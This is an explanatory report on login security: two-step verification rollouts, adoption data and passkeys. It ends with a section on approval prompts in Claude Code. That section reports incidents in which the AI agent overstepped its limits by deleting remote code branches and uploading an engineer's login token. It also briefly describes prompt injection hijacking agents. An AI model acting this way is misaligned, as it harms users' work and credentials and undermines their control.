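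A user who loses a phone can be permanently locked out of an account. Büttner and Gruschka worked out which devices each participant depended on to log in or recover an account. Ten of the 94 Google users and 16 of the 91 Apple users could lose their account if they lost their main phone. Services can reduce this risk by making recovery easier, but that gives attackers another way into the account. Most of the Google accounts in the study got a low security score because their owners could recover them through a backup email address, which the researchers assumed to be poorly protected.

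People who know they are targets still decline two-step login, which is harder to explain. A 2017 paper by Google and University of California researchers, as reported in Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* (2018), found that only 3.1 per cent of users switched on a second factor after recovering a hijacked Gmail account. Some may have thought a new password solved the problem, and others may not have known about the option.

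### Is it rational to refuse?

Cormac Herley, one of the four 2012 raters, had argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice usually have good economic reasons. The paper covers password rules, advice on spotting fake web addresses, and browser warnings about a site's security certificate. It does not discuss two-step login, but the same reasoning applies.

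Everybody who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose that the advice reduces a person's yearly chance of an attack by Δ*p*, and that an attack does harm *H*. The advice is worth following only if:

cost < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley took an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fell victim to phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours, or 600 minutes, sorting it out. The average user therefore lost 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year. Even if this prevented every attack, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved.

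Users had little financial reason to turn on two-step login. Herley estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, which a minimum-wage worker would earn in less than three minutes. Banks usually refunded the loss, and US rules limited even a careless customer's liability to $50 if they reported the theft within two days.

He thought that security experts overestimated the value of their advice because they considered the worst case rather than the average case that users experienced. As far as he could tell, every certificate warning that users saw was a false alarm. He said in a note at the end that he was not concluding that people should stop taking precautions. He advised experts to recommend fewer precautions and to treat users' time as valuable.

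The same calculation comes out closer for two-step login, assuming that entering a code takes 20 seconds and, as Herley does, that a hijacking victim loses ten hours. At his rate of 0.37 per cent, a perfect second step would save the average user 2.2 minutes a year. Microsoft's rate for business accounts without MFA, about 1 per cent in five months, is roughly 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a second step that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would save about 14 minutes a year.

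| How often the user enters a code | Minutes spent per year | Worth it if it saves 2.2 minutes? | Worth it if it saves 14 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 122 | No | No |
| Once a week | 17 | No | No |
| Every 30 days | 4 | No | Yes |

The table leaves out time spent on setup and lockouts, which would count against the second step. It also leaves out everything a victim might lose besides time. But it does show how much the value of the second step depends on the service's design, since Google's 30-day rule for trusted browsers made it far more worthwhile for the user.

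People do seem to respond to these costs and risks, though imperfectly. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) gave participants a simulated bank account, told them the risk of a break-in, and let them decide whether to use two-factor login. More than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and they were more likely to do so when the risk was higher. Users of real accounts, however, are not told their risk of a break-in.

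### Who bears the loss, and how often attacks happen

Herley's case is strongest for bank accounts, where someone else covers the loss. No bank can refund private photographs or years of email. A hijacked account can also harm other people. Milka's slides include the log of one break-in that lasted less than 14 minutes. The hijacker deleted Google's warning, exported the victim's contacts, emailed them phishing links, and set up a filter to hide replies that mentioned hacking. Some of those contacts might lose their own accounts, even if the break-in takes up only an afternoon of the owner's time. A user who considers only their own time ignores this harm to others and will choose too little protection.

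With a work account, the employer pays for the time staff spend on login codes and also bears most of the damage from a break-in. It can therefore weigh that time against the damage, which an individual employee has little reason to do.

The rate of attack is much less certain. Bitkom found that 61 per cent of German internet users had been victims of cybercrime within 12 months, with an average loss of 219 euros. The BSI's 2026 survey put the share at one in ten, according to Euro Security's *One in ten Germans is a victim of cybercrime* (2026). Both figures are far higher than Herley's 0.37 per cent, but they cover much more than stolen logins. The most common crime in Bitkom's survey was online shopping fraud, which a second login step does little to prevent when the seller is the fraudster. Neither survey figure shows how many account takeovers a second step would have stopped, which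 is the number needed for the sum.

Risk also varies widely around the average. Milka estimated that an account was more than 10 times as likely as a typical one to be hijacked if its owner's details had appeared in a data breach, and more than 500 times as likely if the owner had fallen for a phishing page. A second step is probably worth the effort for these people, but many of them do not know they are at risk. Google often knows, because it collects stolen passwords and can see unusual logins.

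Herley had suggested directing security advice at the people most at risk, and login challenges do something similar by asking for more proof only when a login looks suspicious. Doerfler and colleagues found that Google's system as a whole stopped over 99.99 per cent of bot attacks and 92 per cent of phishing attacks. They thought that a user who had only registered a phone got protection similar to two-step login. At Google, then, people who declined two-step login gave up less protection than Microsoft's 99 per cent would suggest. But this protection depends on having a phone or other device on file. Without one, Google sometimes had to fall back on questions such as where the user had last logged in, which stopped only one phishing attack in ten.

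## Two-step login made the default or compulsory

In May 2021, Google began switching on two-step login for people who had never asked for it. GitHub and Microsoft later went further and required some users to have a second factor. Wherever these companies published figures, uptake rose quickly. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the new setting or rule, because companies often acted just after an attack or another crisis.

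### Google's automatic enrolment

By February 2022, Google had switched on two-step login by default for more than 150 million people, who could switch it off again, and had made it compulsory for over 2 million YouTube creators. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, a post on Google's blog, reported a 50 per cent fall in compromised accounts "among those users", but did not give separate figures for the two groups.

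The 50 per cent decrease could mean half as many break-ins as before, or half the rate among people without two-step login. 9to5Google quoted Google as making the second comparison. But Google enrolled only "correctly configured" accounts, according to Neowin's *Enabling 2-Step Verification led to a 50% decrease in Google accounts being compromised*. The owners of these accounts had probably given Google a working phone number or device, and may have been safer to begin with. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised, so the decrease could have been 5,000 break-ins or half a million.

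A 50 per cent reduction is also far smaller than the 99 per cent that Microsoft's researchers estimated for business accounts. One likely reason is that Google's login challenges already stopped most attacks on people with a phone on file, so two-step login could prevent only some of the rest.

Kim does not say how many people switched the second step off again, which would be the best sign of whether users accepted it. An account counts as enrolled as soon as Google changes its setting, so the 150 million figure shows how far Google had got but is weak evidence of what users wanted. Google did reduce the risk of lockouts by choosing well-configured accounts, since it cannot text a code to someone who has never given it a phone number.

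### GitHub's requirement for programmers

In May 2022 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, announced that it would require two-factor login from people who contribute code, with a target of the end of 2023. A hijacker who takes over one programmer's account can slip malicious code into software that many companies run, and most of the damage falls on people other than the programmer.

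GitHub began requiring two-step login on 13 March 2023, one group of users at a time. It chose the groups by what users' accounts could do or had done. One group had contributed to roughly the top four million code repositories on the site. Under the plan in GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022), staff would check after each group how many users had enrolled, how many had been locked out and how many had asked for help, then adjust the size and timing of the remaining groups. Users who missed their deadline risked losing access to GitHub until they enrolled.

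*Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (GitHub, 2024) reports that nearly 95 per cent of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled by the following April. GitHub calls this an "opt-in rate", although enrolment was compulsory for these contributors. It also reports a 54 per cent increase in two-factor login among all active contributors, including people who only comment on other people's work. This is a relative increase, and GitHub does not give the starting share, so it could be a rise from 30 to 46 per cent or from 50 to 77 per cent.

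GitHub had expected that more users with a second factor would mean more requests for help, but requests about two-factor login fell by a third. Account recoveries that took staff a lot of work fell by 54 per cent. GitHub had redesigned the set-up process before the rollout and automated much of the checking required when users asked to regain access to their accounts. It also encouraged people to register a second method in case they lost the first, and users became 47 per cent more likely to have at least two.

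GitHub also tried to prevent lockouts by asking users, 28 days after set-up, to check that their second factor still worked. GitHub says this helped 25 per cent of users reconfigure their accounts after a mistake or a lost device. If that means a quarter of everyone who saw the check, many people would otherwise have discovered the problem only when they could not log in.

GitHub has not said how many people it locked out permanently. A user who had lost every second factor could recover the account with a cryptographic key, an access token or a device that had logged in before. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) advised anyone with none of these to start a new account, which is a serious loss for someone with years of work attached to the old one.

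These results come closest to answering a question Google's Grzegorz Milka asked in 2018, about how many people a requirement would drive out. About one in twenty of the GitHub users required to enrol had not done so by April 2024. Some of them had probably abandoned their accounts already, and GitHub said late enrolments were still coming in. But GitHub describes itself as home to the world's largest community of programmers, and a programmer whose colleagues and projects are there cannot easily leave. This fits the 2012 raters' remark about organisations with a near-monopoly, and it means a shop or a news site should expect to lose a larger share of its users.

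### Microsoft's requirement for administrators

A thief can do more harm with an administrator's password than with an ordinary employee's, because administrators run an organisation's accounts and systems. Microsoft began requiring MFA from administrators in October 2024, starting with the websites where they manage Azure, its cloud computing service, and their users' accounts and devices. In February 2025, it began extending the requirement to the administration site for Microsoft 365, its office software. Full enforcement there was due on 9 February 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft requires MFA for Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026).

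A second phase started on 1 October 2025 and covered the command-line tools and scripts that control Azure. Users need MFA to create, change or delete resources this way, but not to view them.

Microsoft says that nobody can opt out. The rule covers test systems and the emergency accounts that organisations keep in case every other login fails. But customers with complicated systems could postpone the first phase until 30 September 2025 and the second until 1 July 2026. A customer that used the full postponement could keep running scripts on a password alone for 21 months after the first phase began. After that, an administrator could still ask Microsoft to lift the second requirement temporarily.

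Microsoft announced that it had rolled out the MFA requirement for the Azure portal to 100 per cent of tenants (its customers' separate areas of the cloud) in March 2025. Some customers could postpone until September, so some administrators may not have faced the second step by March. The figure also doesn't show how many administrators had to change anything, because many already used MFA.

The command-line phase seems to have gone more slowly. In March, AzureTest04 (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum, in *Question About Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Behavior*, that the tools still did not prompt for MFA about five months after the start date. The customer may have postponed enforcement, or the user may only have been reading data, so this one complaint is weak evidence of a slower rollout.

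Compulsory MFA is harder to apply to scripts than to people. Some organisations run automatic jobs through an ordinary user account with a stored password, and a script cannot approve a login on a phone. Microsoft tells customers to find these accounts and move the jobs to logins designed for software, which the rule does not affect. This often means rewriting the scripts, and one older method that programs use to submit a password stops working once MFA is on. The 2012 ratings had no criterion for the work of changing the other programs that log in to a service.

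Microsoft has also imposed rules on its own staff. By April 2025, 92 per cent of its "employee productivity accounts" used phishing-resistant MFA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the figure at 99.97 per cent, but it counted pairs of users and devices. An employee with a laptop and a phone may therefore count twice, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft had also made security part of employees' performance reviews. It is now pushing customers towards stronger login methods too. On 1 September 2026, it began making passkeys the default in its login service for organisations, as Fernando and Fernando (2026) report in *Entra News #165*.

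### Workplace logins since 2020

Okta's figures show how MFA spread among employees more generally. Okta sells MFA and counts only its own customers, who have already bought a modern login system, so its percentages are probably higher than those for all workplaces. The average can also change when new customers join. But the figures come from records of actual logins, which are better evidence than surveys.

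| Date | Workforce users who logged in with MFA | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Start of February 2020 | 35% | |
| End of March 2020 | 50% | |
| January 2023 | 64% | At least 90% |
| January 2024 | 66% | 91% |
| January 2025 | 70% | |
| August 2025 | | 100% |

Okta's *New report reveals trends in secure sign-in* (2023) notes that the jump in early 2020 coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. Before the pandemic, many organisations had asked for MFA only on their most valuable systems, according to Okta's *Secure Sign in Trends Report 2024* (2024). When staff went home, companies could no longer rely on the office network to keep strangers out. Growth then returned to a few percentage points a year. The figures for January 2024 come from Okta's *phishing resistant mfa shows great momentum* (2024) and those for 2025 from Liu, who used a revised method, so the last changes in the table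 are approximate. In *Authentication in 2026* (2026), McDermid, Okta's security chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, still gave 70 per cent as the latest figure.

Regulated industries lagged behind professional services and technology companies in using two-step login in January 2023. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023* (2023) put government at 48 per cent, healthcare at 56, finance at 60 and energy at 62, compared with 75 for professional services and 87 for technology companies. Large organisations also lagged, with 54 per cent for those with more than 20,000 employees and about 80 for those with fewer than 700.

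Okta blames old software for much of this. Many regulated organisations depend on programs that accept only a username and password, and large companies have more of these programs to replace. New compliance rules can also slow the change, since the new login system has to satisfy them. Switching is harder for older and larger organisations.

However, part of the gap may not be real. Large companies often use several login providers, and Okta counts only its own MFA. Civil servants who log in with a government smart card may be missing from the count for the same reason. In Liu's revised series, which leaves out regulated environments, healthcare was at 70 per cent in January 2024, 14 points higher than in the old series a year earlier. The change of method probably explains some of that difference.

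The government figures also show that a written mandate may achieve little. Federal agencies in the United States and Australia must use MFA, yet Okta cites repeated audits of US agencies that found it only in some places. An agency subject to such a law still has to find the money and replace the software. GitHub's rule worked differently because GitHub controls the login page and can refuse a user who has no second factor.

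Many private employers do not require MFA for every application either. In July 2026, Yubico and Okta surveyed 1,890 technology and security professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 23 per cent said their organisation did not require MFA for all its applications, while 88 per cent described their organisation as secure. Both sponsors sell login products, and the 23 per cent includes any organisation that exempts a single minor application. Still, the respondents were specialists, and 82 per cent had received security training at work, so they had probably heard of MFA.

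### The Snowflake thefts of 2024

Snowflake runs cloud databases in which companies store and analyse their data, often including customer records. In spring 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts and copy the data. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, reported that it and Snowflake had notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Ticketmaster and AT&T were among the victims. Malware on people's computers had collected the passwords, in some cases years earlier, and Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The passwords were enough to log in because the accounts had no second factor, which Snowflake offered but did not require.

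Within months, Snowflake made MFA the default for password logins in new customer accounts, starting in October 2024, and promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025. It had also signed a secure-design pledge run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

Snowflake took much longer to carry out the promise. In May 2025, it was about to require MFA on its own web interface, but exempted people who connect through data-analysis tools such as Power BI until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). It then replaced the release containing the web requirement with a later one, according to Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Replaced)*. In October 2025, after customers complained that the stages were too complex, it simplified the timetable and moved the final deadline from August to October 2026. The new schedule, set out in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation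 of single-factor password sign-ins*, ends eleven months after the original date and more than two years after the thefts. Even then, trial accounts can keep using a password alone. Customers that needed more time could request an extension, according to Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026).

Automated logins were again a large part of the difficulty. Keboola, a data company that builds on Snowflake, warned customers in *Action Required* that some older connections would stop working once the rollout began on 7 September 2026. Keboola explained that these software accounts cannot add a second factor, so their owners had to replace the password with another method. During the transition, Snowflake had kept a special account type that let programs continue using passwords, which was convenient for customers but also meant that anyone who stole a password could log in with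 it.

### Default, mandate or shock

Uptake can jump when a company changes the default or imposes a mandate, or when a shock such as a breach or a lockdown changes what people think they need. One of these often leads to another. Snowflake changed its default after the thefts and later imposed a mandate. Microsoft launched the programme behind its staff figures in November 2023, four months after a China-based group attacked its login systems.

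The evidence is strongest for mandates that the service itself enforces. Liu reports that Okta began requiring MFA for its customers' administrators in 2024, and that the share using it rose from 91 per cent in January 2024 to 100 per cent by August 2025. In the year to January 2025, the share rose by only about four points among all users, most of whom Okta did not require to use MFA. Both groups heard news of breaches, so that news cannot easily explain why only the administrators reached 100 per cent. That figure is to be expected when nobody can log in without MFA, and it excludes anyone who gave up.

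Okta's data also make it fairly clear that the lockdowns caused the 15-point jump in two months, which would have taken about three years at the earlier rate. But the data cannot separate the effect of the shock from that of the mandates that followed, since employers usually decide how their staff log in. Some of the jump may not reflect new rules. If a company already asked for a second step only outside the office, its employees would have started using MFA when they went home, and Okta would have recorded this as new adoption although neither the policy nor their settings had changed.

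Timing can also rule out a shock as the cause of a rise in adoption. Liu expects retailers to adopt more MFA because the criminal group Scattered Spider targeted them in early 2025. But MFA adoption in retail had already risen from 43 to 52 per cent in the year to January 2025, so those attacks cannot explain that increase.

The effect of making two-step login the default is the least certain. Google's is the only large case here, and Kim's figures for it also include a mandate for YouTube creators and omit how many people opted out. Companies that introduce a change in stages could produce better evidence. GitHub could compare users already subject to its requirement with similar users not yet subject to it, since both groups would have read the same news about breaches. Its published results do not include that comparison.

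## Passkeys: a stronger login redesigned to be easier

GitHub and Microsoft got reluctant people to use a second login step by requiring it. The designers of passkeys instead tried to remove the reasons for reluctance by making the stronger login quicker than typing a password, and they gave up some security to do this. By 2026 many people had a passkey, but most large organisations in an industry survey still relied mainly on passwords.

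### How a passkey works

A passkey login involves a website, a browser and an authenticator, which can be a phone, a laptop or a separate hardware key. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe how the three work together. To create a passkey:

1. The website sends the browser its own identity, such as google.com, and a challenge, which is a random value.
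2. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
3. The device generates a pair of keys for that website alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the website.

To log in later:

1. The website sends a new challenge.
2. The device finds its passkey for that website, and the user unlocks the device.
3. The device signs the challenge, which means that it uses the private key to calculate an answer that no other key could produce.
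4. The website checks the answer with the public key and lets the user in.

If a phishing email takes someone to g00gle.com, spelled with two zeros, they can easily misread the address, but their device has no passkey for it and won't sign. Passing on a challenge from the real google.com, which is how phishers defeat one-time codes, also fails because the signature works only for the address the victim's browser is visiting. Stealing the website's files doesn't help either, since the public key stored there can check a signature but cannot make one.

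These protections apply only to logins that use the passkey. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords, which remain phishable. Websites also make mistakes when they add passkeys. In *The State of Passkeys*, Jannett, Mayer and colleagues tested 103 websites. They found critical flaws on 18, which would let an attacker take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock people out, and at least one flaw they rated high-severity on 53.

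### From hardware keys to synced keys

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passwordless logins, developed the standards behind passkeys. At first, the private key usually stayed inside a small device that plugged into a computer. Nobody could copy the key, so anyone who lost the device lost the key too. The alliance therefore advised people to register more than one device for each account, which *SoK* considers unrealistic for the general public. Two of Yubico's devices would have cost at least $40 at 2020 prices.

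Once phones and laptops had built-in authenticators, people no longer had to buy or carry a separate device. But they still lost the keys stored on a phone if it broke, and people with several devices had to register each one on every website.

Starting in 2021, Apple, Google and Microsoft announced a solution in which their software would copy a person's private keys to their other devices through a cloud account. Someone who buys a new phone can recover the keys by logging in to that account and entering the old phone's passcode.

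The drawback of syncing is that the private key no longer exists in only one piece of hardware. Apple and Google encrypt the copies so that neither company can read them, and Apple allows only ten attempts at the passcode. Even so, *SoK* points out that a synced passkey is only as secure as the cloud account behind it. In *Detecting Compromise of Passkey Storage on the Cloud*, Islam, Arora and colleagues warn that attackers could steal passkeys by breaking into the cloud storage, and that existing defences cannot eliminate this risk without bringing back the recovery problem or disrupting everyday logins.

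The designers of passkeys knew about this trade-off. Lassak, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Why Aren’t We Using Passkeys?*, interviewed an expert involved in the standards who admitted that syncing was not the first choice for security, but saw it as the only adequate way to let people move their keys between devices. Some other interviewees thought syncing removed the whole point of the technology, and one called passkeys "essentially a really good password manager".

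For most consumers, though, the realistic alternative to a synced passkey is a password, which attackers can phish and which many people already store with Apple or Google, so switching makes them more secure. A bank that had planned on hardware-bound keys would be less secure with synced passkeys, and may also break the law by using them. One interviewee's financial company had prepared a passkey login for its customers in September 2022. It stopped when Apple began syncing every passkey, because European identity rules require a credential that stays on one device.

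### What became easier

RSA's SecurID token, which displays a new code every minute, fell short on 12 of the 25 benefits in the 2012 rating. The table below compares the token, the password and a synced passkey on those 12. The passkey ratings are estimates based on the 2012 definitions, for a user who has a recent phone or laptop and unlocks it with a fingerprint or face.

| Benefit | Password | SecurID | Synced passkey | Reason for the passkey rating |
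|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorywise-Effortless | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | One device passcode to remember |
| Scalable-for-Users | 0 | 0 | 1 | The same unlocking works for every account |
| Nothing-to-Carry | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Needs a device, but usually one that people carry anyway |
| Physically-Effortless | 0 | 0 | 1 | A touch or a glance |
| Efficient-to-Use | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Takes a few seconds |
| Infrequent-Errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Some attempts still fail |
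| Easy-Recovery-from-Loss | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Easy only for people who can get into their cloud account |
| Accessible | 1 | 0 | 1 | Offers several ways to unlock |
| Negligible-Cost-per-User | 1 | 0 | 1 | No new device to buy |
| Server-Compatible | 1 | 0 | 0 | The website must change its login system |
| Non-Proprietary | 1 | 0 | 1 | Open standard |
| No-Trusted-Third-Party | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends on the company that syncs the keys |
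| **Total (of 12)** | **8.5** | **1** | **8** | |

Passkeys score almost as well as passwords on the benefits where the token did worst, and a half-point difference is too small to mean much. But passwords are still easier to carry and recover, work with more existing websites and depend less on a third party.

The evidence on speed comes mostly from companies that promote passkeys. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index 2025* (2025) combines data from nine of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. It reports that passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average and succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63 per cent for other methods. But those other methods included codes sent by email and text message, so the comparison is weak evidence about logins where the browser fills in a saved password.

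A five-week field study of 34 employees at an IT company found a more modest gain. Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski compared hardware security keys with passwords plus one-time codes. Keys with a fingerprint reader saved nearly five seconds per login, while keys that needed a PIN were not significantly faster.

A login even five seconds faster than the old one would change Herley's calculation of whether a safeguard is worth the effort. At one login a day, it saves about half an hour a year. Once that saving exceeds the setup time, the new login benefits even people who never face an attack.

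Passkeys may also help websites keep visitors. In the alliance's 2026 survey, 47 per cent of consumers said they were likely to abandon a purchase or login if they had forgotten the password.

### What remained difficult

Syncing makes recovery easier only for people who can still get into their cloud account. Someone who loses every device and forgets the passcode has a serious problem, because Apple and Google cannot decrypt the passkeys. Most websites avoid locking such people out by keeping the password or an emailed link as a fallback, which attackers can also use.

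Passkeys are also designed for people who each have their own device. This does not suit families who share a phone, people who use public computers, or staff who take turns at a reception desk. One organisation told Lassak and colleagues that Microsoft's Windows Hello for Business allowed only ten users per computer, which was too few for such a desk. Fingerprint readers often fail for factory workers because they wear gloves or have dirty hands. Some interviewees worried about people who cannot afford a suitable phone.

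Revoking access can be tedious. *SoK* notes that someone who loses a device, or leaves a partner they shared a passkey with, has to remove the passkey from each website separately. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons examined 111 websites in 2025 and found large differences in how people find, set up and remove passkeys.

People can use passkeys only on websites that offer them. In May 2024, *SoK* found them on 28 of 94 popular websites. Another 31 let people log in through a company that supported passkeys, usually Google. Bhardwaj and Sastry scanned the 100,000 most popular sites and found that support was much more common among the highest-ranked ones. Some websites that offer passkeys make the option hard to find. At Intuit, a financial software company, users had to open the security settings and look under two-factor authentication to add a passkey.

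### Who used passkeys by 2026

The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports on an April 2026 online survey of 11,000 consumers and 1,400 organisations in ten countries. The survey found that 75 per cent of consumers had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and that 68 per cent of organisations had deployed passkeys for their staff or were deploying or piloting them.

Actual use was lower. Just under half of consumers said that they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The survey also asked organisations which login method their employees used most often:

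| Main login method | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Password plus an authenticator app | 28% |
| Password plus a code by text message or email | 18% |
| Password only | 11% |
| **All phishable methods** | **57%** |
| Passkey | 30% |
| Smart card or certificate | 12% |

The alliance's summary describes the 57 per cent as a share of organisations that have already deployed passkeys, but the detailed results show it as a share of all 1,400 organisations. The 68 per cent includes pilots, which may involve only a few employees, so the gap between 68 and 30 per cent is less surprising.

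The alliance exists to promote passkeys, and all these answers are self-reported. Some consumers may have counted any login with a fingerprint as a passkey. The organisations all had at least 500 employees, so the results do not cover small businesses. Only 15 per cent of their respondents worked in cybersecurity or identity management. The 57 per cent figure is more believable than the 75 per cent figure because it is less flattering to the alliance.

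The nine companies in the Passkey Index reported lower figures than the consumer survey, and their records are better evidence than consumers' memories. On average, 93 per cent of the companies' accounts could use a passkey, 36 per cent had one, and 26 per cent of logins used one. The two sources do not contradict each other, because the index counts accounts and logins while the survey counts people.

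Still, 36 per cent is far higher than the figure for two-step login, which fewer than 10 per cent of Google accounts had after about seven years. The companies differ and have prompted many users to create passkeys, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the better design.

### Why companies had not deployed them

The leading barrier for organisations in the alliance's survey was old internal systems (38 per cent), followed by getting a budget (35 per cent), competing security projects (33 per cent), and worries about lost devices and account recovery (33 per cent). Among the 1,258 organisations that identified technical, compatibility or recovery barriers, 39 per cent named shared devices and 39 per cent named the risk that someone could export synced keys.

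These percentages probably count only the more serious ratings. The alliance's figure for the difficulty of persuading employees is 30 per cent, but it asked a follow-up question of 996 organisations, or 71 per cent, that had identified this as a barrier. Of those 996, 53 per cent called it a minor factor and 8 per cent or fewer said it had delayed their rollout.

Recovery may be less of an obstacle at work than for consumers. In the survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access, most often through an administrator. A free website with millions of users has no such administrator. But the organisations' confidence doesn't show that their recoveries succeed, and an attacker can pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone.

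To explore the reasons in more depth, Lassak and colleagues held 28 interviews with security managers, login vendors and experts on the standards between November 2022 and April 2023. The FIDO Alliance supported the study and helped find participants. Thirteen participants reported that their organisations had deployed or were deploying FIDO logins, but six of these used them only as a second factor. Almost all the deployments were for employees. Only one company was preparing a passwordless login for its customers.

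The most common reason managers gave for not deploying the technology was doubt that they needed it. Some thought their existing two-step login was secure enough, and others saw no demand from customers or employees. Managers also mentioned the cost and work involved. Three participants said protecting individual customer accounts was not a priority. A single stolen account costs the company little, while the customer bears most of the loss and has no say in how the login works.

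Old software came up in eight interviews. Programs that control industrial machines or warehouses may stay in use for 30 years, and most cannot connect to the cloud services that handle passkeys. Seven of the organisations raised problems with old software or incomplete support, but only one of the standards experts did. The designers may have underestimated this obstacle because they do not run such systems.

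The team also asked 18 participants to rate 34 possible obstacles as major (2), minor (1) or absent (0). Being unable to get rid of passwords entirely had the highest average, 1.20, followed by friction for users at 1.18. The lack of a standard fallback and incomplete browser support both averaged 1.06. No single obstacle was decisive. The alliance's survey had a similar result three years later, with no answer getting more than 16 per cent when organisations gave their main reason for keeping passwords.

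Employees did not always adopt the better-designed login either. One organisation in the interviews never got more than 65 per cent of its staff to use it, after a year of trying. Its security chief blamed early lockouts and distrust of the employer. At another, some employees ignored their security keys until the company required them.

### Microsoft's schedule for Entra ID

One expert told Lassak and colleagues that business customers rarely ask for FIDO logins but are happy to get them as part of a package. Microsoft is now testing this on customers of Entra ID, its login service for organisations. In July 2026, it announced that passkeys would become the default and that it would stop sending login codes by text message and phone call. One reason it gave was the rise of phishing campaigns that use AI, in which up to 54 per cent of targets clicked, compared with about 12 per cent in traditional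 ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Microsoft starts enabling passkeys for people who use text or voice codes, and prompts them to register one |
| 30 October 2026 | Customers can choose an outside telecoms company to deliver codes |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft stops delivering codes to most users |
| 1 July 2027 | Microsoft stops delivering codes to Global Administrators and external users |

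In the first stage, the prompt appears by default but users can skip it, as Microsoft (2026) told administrators, and the rollout reaches organisations gradually. Administrators can also opt out until February, according to *Passkeys by default and retirement of Microsoft-provided SMS and voice authentication* (2026). From then on, people whose only second factor is a text or voice code will have to register a passkey before they can log in.

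Organisations can still keep text-message logins if they pay a telecoms company to send the messages, while passkeys cost them nothing extra. For years the stronger login was usually more expensive, but for these organisations the weaker one will now cost more.

The plan has already slipped in places. In April 2026, Microsoft shelved an earlier plan to prompt Entra users to register passkeys (Microsoft, 2026). The July announcement set a single deadline of 1 February for everyone, but by mid-September Microsoft had given Global Administrators and external users five more months. Global Administrators control an organisation's whole login system, so the accounts where a break-in would do the most damage can keep the weaker method longest. Microsoft may want to avoid locking out the people who would have to fix everyone else's logins.

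Some of the necessary software was also late. Entra users previously had to set up another method, such as text messages, before they could add a passkey, which pushed them towards the logins Microsoft now wants to retire. Microsoft moved the start of its fix from late October to early November (*Users can register a passkey or passwordless sign-in*, 2026). For some types of passkey, including those in Microsoft's own Authenticator app, the fix will not reach everyone until late February, after the main deadline. Passkeys for internal guest users were due only by the end of 2026 (*Sms Voice Retirement*, 2026). These users will lose Microsoft's text codes a month later.

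On 30 November, *Microsoft Entra ID SMS And Voice Authentication Retirement* (Nair, 2026) set out the schedule for administrators, with the February and July dates unchanged. Microsoft's notices do not include figures for how many people have registered a passkey since September or how many have skipped the prompt. Most users can refuse until February, so comparing registrations before and after the deadline would help to show how much a default achieves without a mandate. Google's figures for two-step login could not show this.

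## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

The designers of passkeys made a stronger login easier by taking work away from the user. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, also reduced the user's work in handling approval prompts in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. But it also transferred the approval decision from the user to a second AI model.

Claude Code usually runs on a programmer's own computer. The programmer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete it. A command can do almost anything the programmer could, such as delete a folder or change a live database, and the agent sometimes does more than its user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post, gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines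 of work on a program) from a remote server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Web pages and files can also contain instructions planted to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

Claude Code originally dealt with these risks by requiring users to approve every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This was safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's earlier post *Beyond permission prompts* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

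### How users avoided the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported how people had been using the prompts:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a single action when asked | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a whole plan when asked | 39% of plans |
| Switched off the prompts from the start | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Wrote a rule that lets certain commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
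| Had ever switched off the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a command | 62% of users |

In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93 per cent. It has not explained the increase, which could reflect less attentive users, better-behaved models or a different way of counting.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Most actions probably are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents that other companies built on Claude appeared to be irreversible.

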